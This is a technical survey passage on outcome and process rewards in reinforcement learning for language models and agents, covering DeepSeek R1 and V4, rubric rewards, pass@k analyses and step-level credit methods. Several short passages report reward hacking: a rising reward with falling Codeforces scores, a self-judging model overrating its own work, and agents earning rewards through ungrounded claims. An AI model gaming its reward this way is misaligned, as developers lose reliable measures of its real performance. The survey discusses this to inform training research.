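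But the same work found that training with outcome rewards can make a model worse at checking steps even as it gets better at judging outcomes. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that solves problems or judges answers well also judges steps well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends measuring the two abilities separately. The objection also remains strong for agents, since the small judge still missed about half of their first errors.

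DeepSeek's remaining objection is that a learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the grader to counter this takes computation and complicates training. DeepSeek saw reward hacking with R1's helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage.

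However, that reward model scored only the final summary of each response, not the steps. The episode is evidence against learned graders in general, including those that judge outcomes, and DeepSeek used neither process nor outcome reward models for R1's reasoning tasks. Graders have improved since 2025, but training can still exploit their mistakes. The resources needed for retraining, on the other hand, depend on how the developer designs the grader.

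### Later models

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher called R1 "quite influential" among people who work on AI. Sang and colleagues credit outcome-based reinforcement learning with a wider change in agents. Earlier agents followed a script for when to plan, search or use a tool, while newer ones learn to make those decisions themselves.

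DeepSeek still uses much of the R1 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, first on examples and then with GRPO. Where results are easy to check, the reward comes from rules or test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped the traditional reward model trained on human preferences. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using a rubric (a list of criteria for good work). Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities.

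This arrangement avoids retraining a separate grader, which DeepSeek complained about in 2025. DeepSeek also describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a model that learns to judge its own work could learn to overrate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that evaluating a model with the same family of judges that supplied its reward is circular, so checking for this problem requires an independent judge. The V4 judge also evaluates trajectories, which may include the steps as well as the result, so this part of the training may not rely purely on outcomes.

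Outcome rewards help to train more than ten specialist models, which then serve as teachers for the final V4 model. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a specialist in the relevant area. It therefore gets a signal at every token rather than learning from outcome rewards directly.

### Tasks with no exact check

Guo and colleagues concede that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

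Even when a task has a definite answer, simple rules can reject a correct response. An agent asked to name a company, for example, might give a valid alternative name or reply in another language. The search agent in *SearchArt* (2026) is rewarded by exact rules where possible, such as matching text or numbers. If the rules can't decide, a language model compares the answer with the reference. The model handles differences in wording, but its rewards are less precise and less stable than those from rules. DeepSeek found that a language model with a reference answer also resisted reward hacking well when answers were a phrase or a sentence long, but this approach didn't extend well to long-form writing.

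For open-ended work, developers have turned to rubrics. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company StepFun that searches the web and writes research reports. Each training task has its own rubric, with a weight for each criterion and negative weights for faults. When the agent has finished, a judge model checks the report against the rubric, and the agent gets one reward for the whole episode. In its simplest form, such a reward is a weighted sum:

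$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, c_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is the judge's finding on it. StepFun first set $c_k$ to 1 if the report fully met a criterion, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it didn't. But judges agreed less with one another and with human experts about which criteria a report had partly met. StepFun therefore removed the middle value. Partly meeting a desirable criterion now counts as not meeting it, and partly showing a fault counts as fully showing it.

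Suppose a report on a merger fully explains the main legal risk (weight 3), partly compares the costs (weight 2) and is partly at fault for giving unsupported figures (weight −2). It would earn 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 on StepFun's original scale and 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 on the stricter one.

A rubric for the finished report is still an outcome reward, however many criteria it has. Two agents that hand in identical reports should get the same score, even if one read every source and the other guessed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the ordinary reward for a correct answer is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the known one. Adding criteria makes the reward denser, much like counting how many tests a program passes, but it doesn't identify which search or decision made the report good. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes another research agent, also applies weighted criteria to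 the final response.

A rubric becomes a process reward when its criteria concern the steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalize spurious reasoning in mathematical solutions that would pass a check of the final answer. A rubric for a research agent could require that the report cite two independent sources, which is an outcome criterion, or that the agent open both sources before citing them, which is a process criterion.

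Moving to rubrics weakens the original case for outcome rewards. A model has to judge every criterion, which takes more compute than comparing two numbers and gives the agent a learned grader to exploit. Checking dozens of criteria per report with a large model was too expensive for StepFun, so it trained a smaller judge to reproduce a strong model's scores and explanations. Sang and colleagues also warn that outcome rewards may increase hallucination in agents that search the open web, because an agent can earn the reward without grounding its claims in facts.

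Developers still only have to describe a good report, not the best way to produce one. But StepFun did teach the agent some of the method before reinforcement learning, by training it on examples of planning, searching, checking sources and correcting mistakes. It also chose PPO over GRPO because it expected that, without PPO's second model, a single final reward would be too coarse for such long episodes.

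## Whether outcome rewards create strategies or amplify existing ones

R1-Zero came to check and rethink its work even though DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. Reinforcement learning may have led the model to discover a new strategy, or the base model may already have checked its work occasionally and training made it do so more often.

### How a rare habit spreads

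Suppose a language model re-checks its work in 2% of its attempts. Attempts with re-checking succeed 60% of the time, and attempts without it succeed 20% of the time. In each round, the developer collects many attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to behave as it did in those. (Real training also uses the failures and moves in smaller steps.)

Of the first 1,000 attempts, 20 include re-checking and 12 of those succeed. Of the other 980, 196 succeed. Re-checking therefore appears in 12 of 208 successes, or 5.8%, and that becomes its share in the next round. If $x$ is the habit's share of attempts now, $x'$ its share in the next round, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ the success rates with and without it, then

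$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \cdot \frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $s_1/s_0$ is 0.6/0.2, so the odds of re-checking triple each round.

| Round | Attempts with re-checking | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 44.9% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 53.3% |

The habit seems to become common suddenly in rounds 3 and 4, although the rule is the same in every round. A sudden rise, such as the increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" late in training, is therefore not evidence that the model has just invented a strategy.

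The verifier checks only the answer, so training reinforces whatever behavior is more common in successes than in failures. This can include re-checking, even if the developer doesn't know the model does it. Bad habits can spread in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, to help find out what makes misaligned traits spread.

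A step grader could reverse the result, because it may count the mistake that a re-check corrects, or the whole detour, as an error. Suppose an attempt earns a reward only if the answer is right and the grader marks no errors in the steps. If the grader marks an error in 80% of the successful attempts with re-checking and in none of the others, attempts with re-checking earn a reward 12% of the time, against 20% for those without. The odds of re-checking then shrink by 40% each round, and after five rounds its share is about 0.16%. In this example, re-checking dies out whenever the grader marks errors in more than two-thirds of the successful attempts that use it. A grader that gave credit for noticing and fixing the mistake could avoid the problem.

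Multiplying a habit's frequency cannot raise it from 0%. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, however, so what matters in practice is whether the habit appears during training. A habit found in one attempt in 100,000 would have appeared about 53 times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, while one found in one attempt in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared.

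Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in whole problems. Noukhovitch sorted the 30 questions of AIME 2025 by how often Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved them before reinforcement learning. The model failed the hard questions in all 32 attempts, and on average it solved the medium ones in 3.8% of attempts and the easy ones in 22.7%. Reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems greatly improved the results on the easy questions, but at the end the model still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. This difference was not visible in the average score, which rose throughout training.

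### What "emerge" can mean

When people say that self-checking emerged in R1-Zero, they may mean that nobody prompted the model to check its work, that nobody rewarded checking directly, or that the base model could not have done it. The re-checking example fits the first two meanings but not the third, because the base model already re-checked its work.

R1-Zero's training also meets both of those conditions. Whether its base model could already check its work is a separate question that researchers can investigate by studying base models.

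### Habits that were there before training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, already produced a fair number of self-reflections. In one response, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Liu and colleagues gave the model 500 questions from the MATH collection and counted reflections by combining a keyword search with a language model's judgment. Earlier critics had found self-reflection in the base models behind smaller imitations of R1-Zero but hadn't tested DeepSeek's own.

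R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflections weren't necessarily associated with higher accuracy. The 60% success rate in the re-checking example may therefore be too high. DeepSeek's observation that "wait" was nearly absent early in training is consistent with these results, since a rare behavior can still become more common during training.

Other evidence suggests that reflection appears before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that it appeared consistently during pre-training. Researchers gave a model reasoning that led to a wrong answer and checked whether it still reached the right one. In one test, the model recognized its own mistake after the researchers added "Wait" to its faulty reasoning.

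By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in reinforcement learning, followed by a gradual rise in reflection, correction and backtracking. It presents this as evidence that the model developed an ability to verify its work. But amplifying an existing ability would also produce a gradual rise from a low starting point, so the rise fits both explanations. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) raises a similar problem with a report that self-verification emerged in a model with about a trillion parameters, because the report omits how often the base model used words that mark reflection.

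In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model mostly lacks habits such as checking its results and abandoning failing approaches. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models solved few puzzles at first. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of them and Llama about 30%. Qwen had been much more likely than Llama to show these habits before training.

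The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so the improvement came from the habits rather than the solutions. Extra length alone did not help. Llama reached only about 30% to 35% when the examples were the same length but filled with placeholder text.

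When the examples showed four habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

Gandhi and colleagues added the habits deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence than counts of the word "wait". It shows that a model's habits before training can determine how much it gains from outcome rewards, but not that reinforcement learning could never have produced the habits in Llama. The models were small and trained on one type of puzzle, with only four attempts at each. Llama rarely showed the habits, but a longer run with more attempts might have sampled and amplified them.

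### New problems, or the same problems more reliably

Counts of habits don't show whether training lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Researchers test this by giving each model many attempts at every problem, before and after training. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve one problem on a two-problem test in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Its average success rate is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

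Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

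A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. It did the same for five out of six hard AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern also held in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

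Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. They compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences. More attempts per problem during training helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning from R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines learning from a stronger model with reinforcement learning. The method samples many attempts to find problems near or beyond the base model's limit, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. It improved both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new reasoning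 patterns came from the teacher, much as Llama's habits came from Claude's examples, and reinforcement learning made them reliable.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, looks at which errors GRPO removes. The analysis, from November 2026, divides a model's single-attempt errors into four groups:

| Kind of error | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|
| Less random sampling would remove it | Falls |
| Taking the most common answer would remove it | Falls |
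| The model sometimes gives the right answer, but gives another more often | Grows |
| The model never gives the right answer in the sample | No change |

Almost all the improvement from GRPO comes from problems where the model's most common answer was already right. When the most common answer is wrong, GRPO makes it more common too, which reduces the chance that another attempt will be right.

Fan traces this to the goal of maximizing single-attempt accuracy. Let $q(a)$ be the share of attempts that give answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. Single-attempt accuracy is then $q(a^*)$, which is the same as

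$$q(a^*) = \tfrac12\Big[2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac12 \sum_a q(a)^2$$

The expression in square brackets is a form of the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic forecast is, written so that higher is better. The remaining term grows as the answers become more concentrated, whether or not they are right. Suppose 30% of attempts give the right answer, while 50% and 20% give two different wrong ones. If the 20% switch to the more common wrong answer, the Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.02, but an objective that measures only accuracy would not change, because accuracy stays at 30%.

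Failed attempts get no reward in the re-checking example, so it can't explain why wrong answers become more common. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to give its most common answer even more often on training problems, where that answer is often right, and does the same on other problems, including those where its most common answer is wrong.

Fan's results strongly support the amplification view for GRPO, but not every algorithm has the same effect. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares several algorithms on two benchmarks. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2% on one and from 26.0% to 29.4% on the other. With 512 attempts, however, GRPO scored below the base model on both, with 48.5% compared to the base model's 51.1% on the first and 41.7% compared to 42.3% on the second. The paper's proposed alternative trains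 the model by lowering the probability of attempts that the verifier rejected. Its lead widened as the number of attempts grew, and it solved problems that the base model had failed hundreds of times.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. Its model writes formal specifications of what programs should do, and was trained on examples of the task before reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 85.7% of about 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. After reinforcement learning, it did better with eight attempts than the earlier version did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and missed one that the earlier version solved.

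The earlier version might still solve some of those 33 problems after thousands of attempts, and one could always require more attempts before calling a problem unreachable. As Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. But within any number of attempts a developer is likely to pay for, reinforcement learning made new problems solvable in this case. Base models often overtake GRPO-trained ones in mathematics as the number of attempts grows, but reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this result.

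### Agents and the limits of four attempts

Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit they found might not apply to agents, because an agent's environment can supply experience that a model doesn't get by writing alone. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent, reports that average and best-of-k performance both rose during reinforcement learning. Cursor concludes that training did more than reweight existing reasoning paths.

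The rise in both scores shows that Cursor's training avoided the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found, at least for the number of attempts Cursor measured. But the rise could also result from amplification. In the re-checking example, training only reweights existing strategies, yet the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises from about 61% to 95%. A higher best-of-k score is evidence of new abilities only if $k$ is so large that further attempts by the starting model would add little.

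*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares single attempts by a trained agent with the best of four attempts by its base model. The agent, CANOPY, was trained with outcome rewards to complete everyday tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that it operates by writing code. It completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks in a single attempt, while its base model, Qwen3-14B, completed 58.9% when any success in four attempts counted. On a harder set that included unfamiliar apps, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. The margin was smaller in software repair, where an agent based on another model averaged 47.9% per attempt and its base model reached 43.8% with the best of four attempts.

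Pu and colleagues show that the trained agent isn't just doing in one attempt what the base model does in four. Their results don't establish their broader conclusion, that reinforcement learning adds capability that resampling can't provide, because a comparison at $k = 4$ can't distinguish a task the base model rarely solves from one it would never solve. If the base model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, it has a 19% chance of solving it within four attempts and a 96% chance within 64, and is almost certain to solve it within 256. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the trained agent will succeed far more often in one attempt than the base model does in four, even though the base model could already do the task.

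CANOPY's training also relied on the base model already succeeding sometimes. Pu and colleagues used its success rate on the hardest training tasks to choose the number of attempts per task, which works only if that rate is above zero.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gives agents many more attempts and compares models before and after post-training on tasks such as calling software functions and shopping on a simulated website. In all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model solved some tasks within 128 attempts that the post-trained model did not. Large gains, where the post-trained model solved tasks that the base model did not, appeared mainly in small models on two of the benchmarks. The losses aren't necessarily due to outcome rewards, since post-training can include more than reinforcement learning. But they show that agents can lose coverage too, and that a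 test with four attempts may miss the loss.

The distinction between amplifying and creating strategies may also matter less in long episodes. Suppose a task requires ten good decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises each rate to 90%, the model will complete the long task about 35% of the time. The base model could already make each decision, but the complete strategy would be new in practice. This could explain large gains like CANOPY's, though showing it would require far more than four base-model attempts per task and evidence of which decisions training had changed.

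## Whether one final reward is enough to learn from long episodes

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every turn of an episode the same advantage, so one bad tool call can penalize dozens of good turns. Zhang argues that whole-episode rewards therefore become less informative as episodes get longer. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however many actions came before it, and only 0.29 bits when the agent succeeds 5% of the time.

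Long tasks also tend to fail more often, and when every attempt in a group fails, the group gives GRPO no training signal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a common response is to add denser signals for single steps. Its popularity doesn't show that it is necessary.

### Credit on short and long household tasks

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it away. The agent must move around and open furniture to find objects. The paper grouped the tasks by the number of actions in the shortest solution and compared GRPO with its own method, BEACON.

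| Shortest solution | GRPO, 1.5B model | BEACON, 1.5B model | GRPO, 7B model | BEACON, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 actions | 76.7% | 96.8% | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| 5 to 7 actions | 73.9% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 94.9% |
| More than 7 actions | 53.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

Part of GRPO's drop on long tasks may be due to their difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no training on ALFWorld, also fell from 71.4% on the short tasks to 49.8% on the long ones. But even the small model could learn the long tasks, since it reached 92.9% on them when trained with BEACON.

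Wang and colleagues also looked at cases where different attempts took the same action in the same situation. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, because of what happened later. After the opposing updates cancelled out, less than 20% of the learning signal remained.

An agent can still learn the right lesson when the same action is rewarded in some attempts and penalised in others. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25% of attempts overall, but in 30% of those in which it opens the fridge early. Without division by the standard deviation, ten attempts with the fridge opened early give, on average, three updates of +0.75 and seven of −0.25. These add up to 2.25 in favour of opening the fridge early and 1.75 against, so the net update is 0.5 in the right direction, and seven-eighths of the signal cancels out. The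 right lesson emerges over enough attempts, but with only a few, chance may decide which way the update goes.

In 39% to 47% of attempts, the agent completed at least one subgoal and then failed the task. A failed attempt gets a negative advantage if others in its group succeed, so Wang and colleagues go too far in describing failed attempts as providing no learning signal. But an agent that found and heated the egg gets the same negative advantage as one that did nothing useful, which means training also discourages the heating.

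BEACON splits each attempt into stretches wherever the agent reaches a milestone that a program can detect, such as picking up the right object. Every action in a stretch that reached its milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step between the action and the milestone. The algorithm compares a stretch only with the same stretch in attempts that got equally far, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. An agent that heats an egg but later puts it in the wrong place therefore still gets credit for heating it. This works well in ALFWorld, where tasks have clear subgoals, but an open-ended research question may have no milestones that a program can check.

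### What theory promises

GRPO's difficulties might come from the outcome reward itself or from how GRPO uses it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares how much data is needed to learn from recorded episodes when each episode has only a total reward and when every step has its own reward.

Their method is like working out prices from shopping receipts that list the items but give only the total. With many receipts covering different combinations of items, each price can be estimated well. In the same way, their algorithm searches for step rewards $\hat r$ that add up to the recorded totals. These estimates then serve as the rewards for an ordinary algorithm that needs one at each step.

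The estimates are useful only if the recorded episodes cover the situations that a better policy would encounter (a policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model). Let $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be the policy that produced the data. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max_h \, \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}_h(s,a)}$$

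If the new policy takes some action in some state 20 times as often as the old one did, $C$ is at least 20. If the old policy never took an action that the new one needs, $C$ is infinite. For episodes of $H$ steps and $N$ recorded episodes, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

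Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average reward under the estimated step rewards. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct, and $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to a constant.

$C$ compares single steps, whereas researchers had expected outcome supervision to require coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of 50 steps, and no choice affects the later states. The ratio for the whole trajectory is then $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion, but the theorem uses the single-step ratio, which is 2.

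Estimated step rewards could be badly wrong and still add up to the correct total if an overestimate early in an episode cancelled an underestimate later. The proof has to show that such errors would also cancel for the new policy. Many episodes pass through any common state, with different steps before and after it. If the errors before or after that state varied much between episodes, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. So if the errors cancel reliably in the observed episodes, they also cancel for the new policy.

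Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps $H$, a qualification missing from the abstract in the conference proceedings. Those factors can be large. In their formula, the number of episodes $N$ grows with $H^3$, so keeping the same guarantee while going from 10 steps to 50 takes 125 times as many episodes. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real requirement may be much lower.

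The theorem doesn't address exploration, because it assumes recorded episodes that already cover the necessary actions. An agent that never succeeds can't produce such a record. The theorem also counts only episodes, not the compute needed to fit the rewards and find a good policy. GRPO doesn't estimate step rewards, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The distinction between step coverage and trajectory coverage also matters less for language models. When a state consists of all the text so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that step coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. They define process rewards to add up to the outcome reward, and their theorem doesn't account for knowledge that a human or model judging the steps could add beyond what the outcomes contain.

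A second theorem concerns step rewards that developers calculate from outcomes. *Math-Shepherd* scores a step by the chance of success after it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that training on such scores can lead to a worse policy. They also prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success preserves the best policy. If the chance goes from 20% to 50% to 100%, the changes add up to 80 percentage points, which is the difference between the end and the start, whatever happens in between. Rewarding the scores themselves also rewards an agent for passing through promising positions along the way.

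### How often a group of attempts is informative

With GRPO, a task contributes to the update only if its group contains both successes and failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $n$ attempts succeed with probability $p^n$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of a mixed group, which Pu and colleagues call signal coverage, is therefore

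$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |

Coverage falls again when the model has nearly mastered a task, since most groups then contain only successes. For hard tasks, the term $p^n$ is negligible, so a developer who wants coverage $\tau$ needs about

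$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. Coverage of 80% takes 32 attempts at a success rate of 5%, and about 1,600 at 0.1%.

The formula makes large groups look more useful than they are. At a success rate of 5%, 32 attempts contain 1.6 successes on average, whether they form one group or four groups of eight. The four small groups produce an average of 1.35 mixed groups, while the large one produces 0.81. The extra signal from a large group therefore comes from making more attempts, which a developer could also do by training for longer with small groups.

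Larger groups make the training signal steadier. When only one attempt in a group of $n$ succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure's is $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so the update depends mostly on one attempt that may have been lucky. This happens more often in small groups. Among mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, 83% of groups of eight have a single success when the success rate is 5%, compared with 40% of groups of 32.

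### CANOPY: more attempts with a simple reward

Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards seem inadequate for long episodes because developers sample too few attempts at each task and repeated training on a small set of tasks narrows the model's behaviour. Their training recipe, CANOPY, addresses both problems and keeps a simple outcome reward. On AppWorld, an attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

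The agent makes 32 attempts at each of 90 training tasks, and the algorithm updates the model once on all 2,880 attempts, so the model never trains on attempts from an older version of itself. A small penalty for drifting from the original model helps keep the agent's behaviour varied. An attempt can last up to 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, with no separate limit on how much the agent writes in each turn, so the agent can learn where to think at length. The loss weights all of the agent's tokens equally, so tokens in long attempts don't count for less. Pu and colleagues also keep the hardest tasks, which earlier researchers had dropped as harmful to training.

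The main run took 90 steps and 259,200 attempts, which averaged 42.5 turns each. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. The hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the agent had mastered the easier ones.

The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. They excluded training tasks from any repository that appeared in the test. They limited training to 16 attempts per task because each episode took more compute. They also deducted 0.2 from the reward when the agent produced no testable patch, so the reward was slightly more detailed than plain success or failure.

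| Test | Limits at test time | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, standard | 50 turns | 22.8% | 79.5% |
| AppWorld, standard | 100 turns | 32.4% | 83.2% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 100 turns | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80 turns | 31.3% | 47.9% |

These figures are averages over four attempts per task. Raising the limits on turns and context helped the untrained AppWorld agent more than the trained one, but the untrained agent still scored 47 points lower than the trained agent did with the lower limits. In February 2026, the trained agent ranked first on the AppWorld leaderboard.

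To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld agent with one setting changed at a time.

| Change to the recipe | Standard AppWorld score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| No hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for drift | 72.5% | −7.0 |
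| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates on each batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run. Pu and colleagues estimate that randomness in the test attempts adds an error of about half a point, but they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *BLPO* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 3.6 points across three GRPO runs on ALFWorld. If AppWorld runs vary as much, the difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance, and those of 5 to 7 points are uncertain too. The two largest differences are probably real.

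Their causes are less clear. With 8 attempts per task and the same number of steps, the agent trained on a quarter as many attempts in total, so the 16.4-point drop combines the effects of smaller groups and less experience. Pu and colleagues call a test with the same total number of attempts the most important open check on their central claim. Splitting each batch into two updates also changed several things at once, including the number of updates and the amount of data behind each.

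The small effect of the fraction-based reward doesn't show that process rewards are unnecessary, because that reward still scores only the finished result. Pu and colleagues also tested it only with 32 attempts per task. They argue that partial credit compensates for too few attempts, so it should help most with 8 attempts per task, which they didn't try.

Fixing a problem with the testing system mattered as much as any of these settings. Before the fix, similar runs stalled at about 47% because software faults were silently corrupting the environment. Afterward, comparable recipes reached 73% to 74%. With a reward of 0 or 1, a server crash looks the same as a mistake by the agent, so CANOPY excludes attempts that end in such a crash from the update.

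### Better results with credit for steps

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, provide some of the best evidence for adding step rewards. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each episode, it estimates the probability that each step made progress. If $p_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task, the step's advantage in ALFWorld becomes

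$$A_k = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

For example, if the scores have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a step with a score of 0.55 gains 2 and one with a score of 0.05 loses 0.5. The GRPO term still accounts for the outcome. The step scores separate good actions from bad ones even when every attempt fails, which happened for 9 of 16 tasks in the first round of ALFWorld training. In one of these groups, the judge gave high scores for reaching the fridge, opening it and taking a potato, and scores near zero for actions that had no effect.

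The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They also tested GiGPO and GraphGPO, two methods that use only outcomes to assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO finds attempts that passed through the same state and compares what followed. GraphGPO does something similar with a graph of all the states the attempts visited.

| Method | Source of step-level credit | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
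|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | Outcomes | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | Outcomes | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | Judge | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | Outcomes and judge | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success by 23.7 points in familiar rooms and 29.2 in new ones. These are averages over three training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The agent reached 80% success after 70 rounds, while GRPO alone didn't reach it in 150. The judge cost less than $20 per run, and training took less time overall because the agent finished its episodes sooner.

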